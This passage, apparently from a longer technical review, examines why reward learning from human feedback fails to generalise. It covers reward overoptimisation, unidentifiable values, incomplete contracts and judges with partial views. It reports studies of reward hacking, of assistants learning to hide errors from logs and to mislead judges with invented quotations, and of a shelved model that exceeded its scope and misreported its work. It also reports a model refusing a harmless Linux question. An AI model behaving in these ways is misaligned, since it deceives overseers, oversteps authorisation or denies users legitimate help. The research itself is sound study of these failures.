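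Gao and colleagues had also varied the number of comparisons, but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory implies that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the limit that the data sets by only 41%. The allowed divergence should also grow roughly with log M. If it grows more slowly, some of the information in the comparisons goes to waste, and if it grows faster, the policy may over-optimise.

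Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 prompts outside the training data, the best gold score followed the predicted curve closely, but for the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. The experiments used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

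The gains show that more feedback from the same judge can help, but each further gain takes much more feedback than the last. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from more judgements and how much from more varied prompts. The fourth premise of the non-transfer argument, that more feedback of the same kind does not restore a missing condition, depends on that difference.

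### Feedback that follows the policy

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on whatever the policy currently does, which is how feedback throughout training prevented the endless rallies in Pong. In the worked example, the overrated action would soon dominate the new data, and people would rate it lower, provided they had something better to compare it with. If both options in every pair are the same worthless action, the reward model learns nothing from the comparisons.

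The curves of Gao and colleagues suggest how much fresh feedback might help. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69 times b·d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d.

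Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small language models and a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest comparisons. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

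Theory also gives a reason to expect fresh feedback to work. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of direct preference optimisation that collects each batch of comparisons from the current policy. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more informative answers. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε then grows with log(1/ε), but it can grow with 1/ε² when the policy learns only from the starting policy's answers. For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000.

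The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy has a simple mathematical form and that the judge's choices follow the true preferences. It also assumes that the first batch is large enough to contain some information about good answers. Kim and colleagues cite a worst case in which the starting policy almost never produces the best answer, so even a learner with fresh feedback needs an enormous number of samples. Ibarz and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where an untrained player almost never scored.

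When new judgements are too expensive, developers can reweight the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This can make a reward model more accurate on the kinds of answers the policy now produces, but only if the data includes some of them.

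### Limits on optimisation and ensembles

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move into unfamiliar behaviour. In the earlier example of the overrated action, if everything else the starting policy does is worth 10 points, the best penalised policy still chooses the worthless action 89% of the time when β is 10. Raising β to 20 reduces this to 8%, but also makes it harder for the policy to learn real differences. With β at 20, a policy that began by choosing equally between a worthless action and one worth 10 points would still choose the worthless one 38% of the time after training.

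Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they had some evidence that this result depended on the training settings. Stopping at the right point would still help, but developers can't find that point from the proxy score, because it keeps rising.

Another option is to train an ensemble of reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models give the worthless action scores of 100, 20 and 0. Their average is 40, so a policy trained on the average still chooses it over an action worth 10. A policy trained on the lowest of the three scores avoids it. But models trained on the same comparisons can easily share mistakes. If all three overrate the action and give it 100, 90 and 80, even the lowest score is far too high. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023),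 whom Aouad and colleagues cite, conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which is another name for exploiting errors in a reward.

### Separate scores and drift monitoring

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using a single score is part of the problem, because it combines qualities such as accuracy, safety and style, and training can increase whichever one affects the score most while the others get worse. Their preference model instead compares answers on three learned dimensions. The training method rescales these to the same spread before combining them, so that none dominates just because its numbers are large. The model can also represent circular preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot.

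A drift monitor tracks how much of the variation between answers comes from each dimension. If the shares shift from 40%, 30% and 30% to 80%, 10% and 10%, the policy may be exploiting the first dimension. The system then reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty until the balance improves.

An eight-billion-parameter language model trained with the full method beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 56.51% of the time, after a correction for length. The win rate was 41.92% for the same kind of training with an ordinary reward model and 44.21% for a version of the new method with only one dimension. The drift monitor made little difference in the first pass through the training prompts, but by the fifth, runs with it scored 8.65 percentage points higher because runs without it had deteriorated.

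GPT-4 Turbo also judged these comparisons. The main experiments used only one starting model and one set of preference data. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a quality that the preference model doesn't represent. The monitor could also miss an error that raised all three dimensions together, because their shares of the variation might not change. Making the monitor too sensitive gave worse results than turning it off, because the system then suppressed real improvements too.

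### Tests of generalisation

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their ranking of the same answers when the prompt changes, as a good one should. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, and each answer came with prompts for which it was the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop.

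Across 24 reward models, the highest accuracy on pairs of answers was 69.97%, where guessing would give 50%. When a model had to rank the right answer above all three others, the highest accuracy was 49.27%, where guessing would give 25%. The second test is closer to how training uses a reward model, because one overrated answer among many is enough to mislead the policy. But the benchmark measures sensitivity to requested styles, and its answers do not come from a policy trained against the reward model. It therefore shows that generalisation is limited, but not how much worse it becomes under optimisation.

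Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models learn from a "closed distribution" of preference data that does not represent the people who eventually use the system. In one of their examples, a version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently confusing a computer program with a living creature. Refusing requests that mention killing may have suited most of its training examples, but it was wrong for a routine technical question.

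### A difference of degree or kind

One could argue that open tasks differ from closed ones only in how much feedback they need. The coverage coefficient can be any value from 1 upwards, and even Pong had poor coverage until judges saw the later rallies. The reward models of Aouad and colleagues improved answers to prompts that were not in their data, so feedback doesn't need to include every situation exactly. People can also keep giving feedback after a system's release, because it keeps producing new behaviour for them to judge.

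This argument is stronger for new behaviour than for new situations, because developers can generate as many of a policy's answers as they like but can't collect requests that users haven't made yet. Even situations that already exist can be too rare to find in testing. If one request in 10,000 triggers a serious mistake, a system that handles a million requests would make the mistake about 100 times, yet 1,000 random tests would have a 90% chance of missing it. Developers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

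Developers can create some rare situations on purpose and give them more weight in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a goal that matches the intended one in most training situations but not all. A policy that loses 10 points in one situation out of 1,000 loses only 0.01 on average, so training for the highest average reward may leave the wrong goal in place. The paper proves that training to minimise the largest expected regret avoids this if it comes close enough to the optimum. But the training process must be able to produce the situations where the two goals differ, and someone must be able to tell what the right behaviour would have been.

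When a situation first appears after release, the main question is whether people can recover from the first mistake. If a chat assistant refuses a harmless question about Linux, users can complain and developers can collect new comparisons before most of the other mistakes happen. A robot that gives a patient a fatal dose also produces feedback, but too late to save that patient. In the extreme case, a system is so capable that a failure would leave people unable to correct it, so nobody could safely test for that failure even once.

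For many language tasks, people can address gaps in a reward model's training data by sampling the missing situations or fixing the first errors. They can do neither when a situation can't be reproduced beforehand and the first mistake is irreversible. The reward model then has to be right without any feedback from that situation, and success on tasks where people could keep correcting it is weak evidence that it will be.

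## Values that the feedback does not reveal

Suppose a robot learns to tidy rooms from people's choices between pairs of video clips, and none of the rooms contains a vase. People prefer the clips in which the robot puts away more items. Two reward functions fit their choices equally well. One gives a point for each item put away, and the other also deducts ten points for breaking a vase. If the robot puts away six items in one clip and four in the other, both functions give a difference of 2 and predict that people will prefer the first clip 88% of the time. The two functions have the same loss on every pair in the data.

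The two functions can rank routes differently when there is a vase to break. Suppose the robot can put away six items by taking a direct route that knocks the vase over, or five by taking a detour that avoids it. Both functions score the detour 5, but the direct route scores 6 under the first and −4 under the second. More comparisons from rooms without vases would not show which function matches people's preferences.

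The vase example also violates the coverage condition, but the criteria can be incomplete even when coverage is good. If half the clips show the robot breaking vases and judges are instructed to consider only speed, the data includes the behaviour but not what people think of it.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Researchers first studied this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions under which an observed policy is the best one. There are a great many, including one that gives zero to everything and so makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb excludes the all-zero reward, but the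 behaviour is not evidence that the person's preferences are so strong.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates this kind from the ambiguity that arises because the learner has watched a person in too few environments, which the learner can remove by watching the same person in others. If the learner can choose any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of possible states and ε is the permitted error. With ε at 0.01, going from a thousand states to a million raises the logarithm from about 11.5 to 18.4.

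For the tidying robot, a useful environment would be a room with a vase in it. The designer can easily provide one, but only after thinking of vases. The theorem assumes that the learner has a complete list of states to vary, which the designer of a home robot doesn't have.

### What comparisons can pin down

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of a reward function different kinds of feedback reveal given unlimited data. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

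If people compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including a single step against no step at all, their choices determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. They also fix the zero point, because an empty stretch has zero reward. If people compare only complete runs from the start, their choices leave two things undetermined. First, reward can move between earlier and later steps in ways that add the same constant to every run's total, which does not affect which policy is best. Second, the reward can take any value for anything the system could never reach in the training environment, such as a broken vase when the training rooms have no vases.

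A judge who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who sometimes does about how much better one option is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate depends on the gap in value, so someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A 1 point more than B. Someone who picks A every time reveals only that A is better. Suppose such a judge ranks a robot's fast, clean run above a slow one, and the slow run above a fast one that breaks a vase. The rewards could be 6, 5 and 4, or 6, 5 and −4. If hurrying breaks the vase one time in five, it is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 on average in the first case and 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.0 in the second, while going slowly is worth 5 in both. The robot should hurry in the first case and go slowly in the second, even though the judge's rankings are the same in both.

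Demonstrations leave more uncertainty about a person's values when the environment changes. Suppose a person carries boxes quickly past a shelf, and one time in ten something falls off it. The person's behaviour reflects only the average value of doing this. That average is 1 if the reward is always 1, but also if the reward is 2 when nothing falls and −8 when something does. In a room with a less stable shelf, where things fall half the time, the averages are 1 and −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any feedback with this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the same actions have different effects in the new environment. The result requires that the reward can vary with an action's outcome, as it does here. Comparisons between clips in which things fell and clips in which they didn't would distinguish the two rewards.

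Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, accept that several rewards will fit the demonstrations and propose a rule, based on the average of those rewards, for choosing what to do in a new setting. Any such rule has to add something the demonstrations did not contain. For example, if the candidate rewards favor breaking vases as often and as strongly as they penalize it, the average reward for breaking one is zero.

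### Separating goals from mistakes

The results so far assume that the learner knows how people turn their goals into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

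Consider a woman who always walks around the vase. At least three descriptions fit.

- She wants the vase to survive and plans well.
- She wants to smash the vase and always chooses the action that serves her goal worst.
- She has no goals at all and simply follows a fixed habit of walking around vases.

The second description reverses both the reward and the planner of the first. The two predict the same behaviour in every room, so watching her in more environments can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

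The same trick works on comparisons. Add a number k to the Bradley–Terry formula to represent how the judge's choices respond to reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B))).

The probability of choosing the first option is 0.73 both when k = 1 and the rewards are 2 and 1, and when k = −1 and the rewards are −2 and −1. RLHF rules out the second reading by assuming that k is positive.

Without any such assumption, a machine can't guarantee much. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, and can't tell which is which. Choosing wrongly loses 2 points compared with the better action. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, whichever action is better, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the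 largest possible loss.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning a sensible explanation into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, so both are about equally simple. The explanation with no goals is among the simplest, because every explanation must reproduce the behaviour and this one adds almost nothing else.

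They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, and people disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are mistakes. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The other results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

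### Assumptions that narrow the field

The theorem does not rule out learning people's goals. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. A very modest assumption, that judges pick the better option more often than not, is enough to exclude the mirror image.

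Feedback does not distinguish a preference from an ordinary bias. If judges choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, they may value detail or they may mistake length for quality. A learner that treats every consistent choice as a preference will conclude that they value length. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this point about reward learning in general. Standard methods do not separate preferences from beliefs, biases and moods, so the learned reward reflects the judge's whole state of mind at the time.

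A bias can even help the learner infer what a person wants, if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about which one they want. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But a learner that assumed this person was rational would misjudge how much they fear falling in.

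Under other assumptions, a learner can get information from things that nobody intended as feedback. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses the fact that people have usually been acting in a room before the robot arrives. If a vase is still standing, they have probably been avoiding it. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it in 10% of weeks, and someone who cared would break it in 1%. The vase would have a 12% chance of surviving 20 weeks in the first case and an 82% chance in the second. A robot that began with even odds and found the vase intact after 20 weeks should be about 87% sure that the person cares. In the paper's simple test environments, a robot that reasoned this way reached a door without breaking the vase, although its reward function had no penalty for breaking it. The method depends on a model of how people would have behaved,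 and an untouched object in a cupboard reveals little.

A language model is a much broader source of assumptions. Before anyone collects comparisons, it has already learned from a huge amount of text in which people mind when their vases break. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model clarified ambiguous instructions to a robot with an average accuracy of only 76.4%, but using the clarified instructions still improved the learned rewards on preferences that were not in the training data.

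*Residual Reward Models* (2025) had a language model write reward functions. On one set of tasks, the model's reward was the best of the three starting points tested. For a walking task, the model correctly identified speed, upright posture and height as the three things that mattered, but combined them in a way that rewarded not walking. The tidying robot could make a similar mistake if it has learned that people dislike broken vases but not how many minutes of tidying a vase is worth.

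Pretraining is therefore a good reply to the non-transfer argument when most people share the values in question and have written about them. It helps less with a family's particular wishes, because no text on the internet records, for example, which of a child's drawings her parents want to keep.

### Terms that nobody writes down

Employers face a similar problem, since no contract lists everything an employee should avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. Economists define a complete contract as one that specifies what the worker receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting take time, and courts can't check some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a matter open until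 they know more.

Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, but neither party expects the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the law and shared norms, which fill in what the worker's contract leaves out. She can predict that other people would blame her for breaking the vase, and she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

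Writing the norms into the reward function would not solve the problem, because they depend so much on context. Nobody minds a broken vase if the boxes hold medical supplies for badly injured patients, but those patients may mind very much if the vase is sacred to them. A rule to disturb the surroundings as little as possible would be wrong in some of these cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a reliable system must be able to predict how a community would judge an action in context, and must count any disapproval against the action.

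They also draw on a result about jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect aims that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. The best contract may therefore be a fixed salary, even though the scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a designer who can reward a robot for speed but not for care may get better results by rewarding speed less.

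*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models. A complete contract for a chat assistant would have to specify the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt, and there are too many to list.

One weakness of comparing a machine to a worker is that the worker avoids the vase partly because she has a job, a reputation and a conscience, and a machine may have no equivalent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building in a penalty for actions that a community would consider wrong. But the designer must then get the size of that penalty right, and the penalty becomes one more part of the reward that the machine has to learn from feedback.

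### Treating the stated reward as evidence

One way to handle missing terms is to treat the reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She tests it in places with grass and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

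Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training).

Here β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this formula to work out which true rewards are likely, given the one Alice wrote.

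Suppose the robot considers three possible values for a square of lava, +10, 0 and −10, and initially treats them as equally likely. There was no lava in training, so all three explain Alice's choice equally well and remain equally likely. A short route crosses one square of lava and is worth 5 points before counting the lava, while a detour is worth 3.

| Value of lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
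| +10 | 15 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| −10 | −5 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |
| Worst case | −5 | 3 |

As with an ensemble of reward models, a robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava, while a risk-averse one that goes by the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with risk-averse planning in a simulated grid and report that the combination did much better than taking the reward literally. In some tests the robot worked from raw observations with no separate signal for lava, so the designer did not even have to anticipate lava enough to provide one.

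The calculation is hard because the robot must consider every reward that Alice might have written and work out the behaviour each would have produced. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that this is intractable unless the set of possible rewards is small and finite. It also makes designers' job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each training environment and then inferring one true reward that explains them all.

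A more serious objection is that in open tasks, where every home contains things that the training rooms did not, a robot that avoids whatever it can't evaluate would avoid a new rug as carefully as lava. The table doesn't distinguish the two. To cross the rug, the robot needs to know in advance that rugs are probably harmless, and it must get that knowledge from something other than Alice's reward function.

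### Keeping the system uncertain

A cautious robot could also ask the person what they want. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine's reward is the same as the person's, so it has a reason to learn more about the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

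Suppose the tidying robot finds a sheet of paper on the floor and estimates a 70% chance that it is rubbish. Throwing it away is worth 4 points if it is rubbish and −6 if it is a drawing someone wants. Leaving it is worth 0.

- Throwing it away without asking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average.
- Asking first, and throwing it away only if the person agrees, is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

The robot should ask as long as the interruption loses less than 1.8 points. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, since switching it off is feedback too.

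The advantage of asking shrinks if people give wrong answers. If the person answers wrongly 40% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 6 = 0.96, slightly less than acting without asking.

The benefit of asking also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, which is a problem if the confidence is misplaced. Suppose the robot's model allows for papers that contain useful information but not for papers with sentimental value. It sees no writing on a drawing and becomes 99% sure that the drawing is rubbish. Asking now improves the expected result by only 0.06 points, so if the penalty for asking is larger than that, the robot throws the drawing away. A machine's uncertainty protects people only if the true reward is among the possibilities it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that a wrong model of human rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with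 high confidence.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested a practical way to ask about missing values. In one simulated task, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. A teacher demonstrating the task may focus on the laptop and pay little attention to how close the cup comes to the person. The robot uses patterns in the demonstrations to work out which features, or aspects of the task, the teacher neglected. It discards what it inferred about these, keeps what it learned about the rest, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have a weight near zero.

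The robot then asks the teacher to compare two movements, chosen to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Most of that uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the movements differ mainly in those. The robot also tells the teacher which features to focus on. The standard method must use its first questions to correct false conclusions from the demonstrations. Starting from the corrected beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% over that method in simulation when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with human users, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations made the learned reward more accurate.

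These results bear on the fourth premise of the non-transfer argument because they show that better-chosen comparisons can recover values that earlier feedback missed. However, Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of features that might matter. It can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list, and it will rarely ask about one that the language model filtering the list wrongly marks as irrelevant.

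### Writing principles down

Developers of language models can also state values in ordinary language, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A written principle can cover situations that none of the comparisons include. For example, "Don't damage people's belongings" applies to vases, laptops and things nobody has invented yet.

Developers need a way to use written principles in training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a principle. Those judgements then train a reward model, just as human comparisons would. Developers can also train a model directly on examples of reasoning from the principles.

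Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both try to account for expectations that users don't state. The constitution, published in January 2026, mostly gives reasons and relies on the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. It asks the model to respect background standards that users would not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language their code already uses. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of companies that build products on its models, then the user's. In 2025 OpenAI added a principle that a model working on its own should stay within an agreed scope.

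But these documents are also incomplete contracts, because their principles conflict and words such as "harm" need interpretation in each case. Training also covers only a finite number of cases, so two interpretations of a principle may agree on all of them and differ on the next. This is a smaller problem for a language model than for a robot trained only on clips, because the language model starts with a great deal of information about how people normally read such words. Whose values belong in the documents is a separate dispute.

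A recent case shows that a model can break a limit even when its developer has stated it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, relied on external tools when that was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

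Users rarely list the tools and accounts that are off limits when they ask for work, and a human contractor would normally check before going further. Jain described a trade-off with what OpenAI calls model laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult, which the new model had improved on. The trade-off resembles the problem of rewarding speed when care is harder to measure, but neither account identifies the cause or attributes it to learning from preferences. OpenAI found the problem before release because it already tested whether its models stayed within scope. A model crossing a limit that nobody had thought to write down would be much harder to catch, because there would probably be no test for it.

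## Outcomes that the person giving feedback cannot assess

Feedback can reward the wrong behaviour when nobody notices a problem, even if people care about that kind of problem and the data includes examples of it. For example, a client who values accuracy might prefer the better-written of two legal memos without realising that it cites a case that doesn't exist. The comparison would then reward the invented case.

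Legal memos, large code changes and month-long projects are harder to judge than a backflip, and what would help depends on why they are hard to judge. A client reading a legal memo may not see all the relevant work, for instance if an assistant reports its conclusions but not the search results that contradicted them. A client who sees everything may lack the legal training to understand it. An experienced lawyer may understand it all but have only ten minutes to check forty citations. Showing people more of the work helps when they were missing information, but gives those short of time even more to check.

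### Judging from a log

The simulated robot that only seemed to hold its object earned approval because the camera hid the gap between the robot and the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this kind of failure in general. In its model, the judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run has the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything, so it assigns each run the value the judge expected rather than its actual value.

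In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. The judge reads only the log. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The driver alone is worth 1, and the driver with CUDA is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4 if the error appears in the log and −5 if the assistant hides it, because the judge dislikes concealment.

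Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The judge then values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value | Value learned from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
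| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to suppress errors, even though the judge dislikes this and partly suspects it. Hiding errors can also receive a higher reward than preventing them. If a more careful method raised the success rate to 55% and logged its errors, its true value would be 0.55 × 11 + 0.45 × (−4) = 4.25, but suppression would still have a higher learned reward of 4.5.

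In this example, suppression no longer benefits the assistant once the judge believes there is more than a five in six chance that silence means a hidden failure. But suspicion can also lead the assistant to attempt installations it should skip. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the assistant should stop after the driver. A judge who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values the silent log at −4.4. An attempt with open logging is worth −2.5, so training favours the pointless attempt because it shows that no failure was hidden.

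Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They assume that the same events always produce the same log. Under that assumption, they prove that a policy that is best according to the feedback but not in reality must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that is not best according to the feedback. They define deceptive inflation by how much the judge overestimates the result, and the definition doesn't require any intention.

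One remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the judge saw and would have believed. In four small tests, this method produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The method failed in the CUDA case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two behaviors from the judge's comparisons. The method also needs an accurate model of the judge's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

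Judges could also become more suspicious as the assistant changes. If they knew that it always suppressed errors, they would value the silent log at −5, and suppression would earn only 3.0. But they would have to discover this from logs that don't show the suppression.

### How approval and correctness came apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

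The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with correctness. For question answering, they tried one reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and another trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

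| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the mistakes can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

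The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations with impressive statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed every test that the judges wrote. These programs were also more tangled, which made the judges rely more heavily on those tests. The judges tried no less hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds instead of 540.

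When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the judges had only three minutes to read a passage that was typically about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. That is too little time to read it carefully, and an expert with more time would have caught more errors. But the task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and it still led to the largest rise in the judges' error rate. Those people had judged arguments written by other people or by GPT-4, so the rise may be partly because the reward model had seen too few arguments like the trained model's own.

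In Pong, new comparisons could fix poor coverage because the judge could tell that endless rallies were bad. Here, judges accepted about two thirds of the trained question-answering model's wrong answers, so new comparisons from the same judges would often have rewarded the mistakes. This supports the fourth premise of the non-transfer argument, at least for judges who don't get more time or better information.

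An automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity was little better than guessing at recognising the flawed programs in this study. Other researchers had built a similar detector that was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs, but those came from a model they had deliberately trained to write them.

### Close calls and hidden differences

If people prefer one answer 55% of the time, a standard reward model concludes that the two are almost equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. His model adds two numbers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

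P(A preferred to B) = σ(d + a × (r(A) − r(B))).

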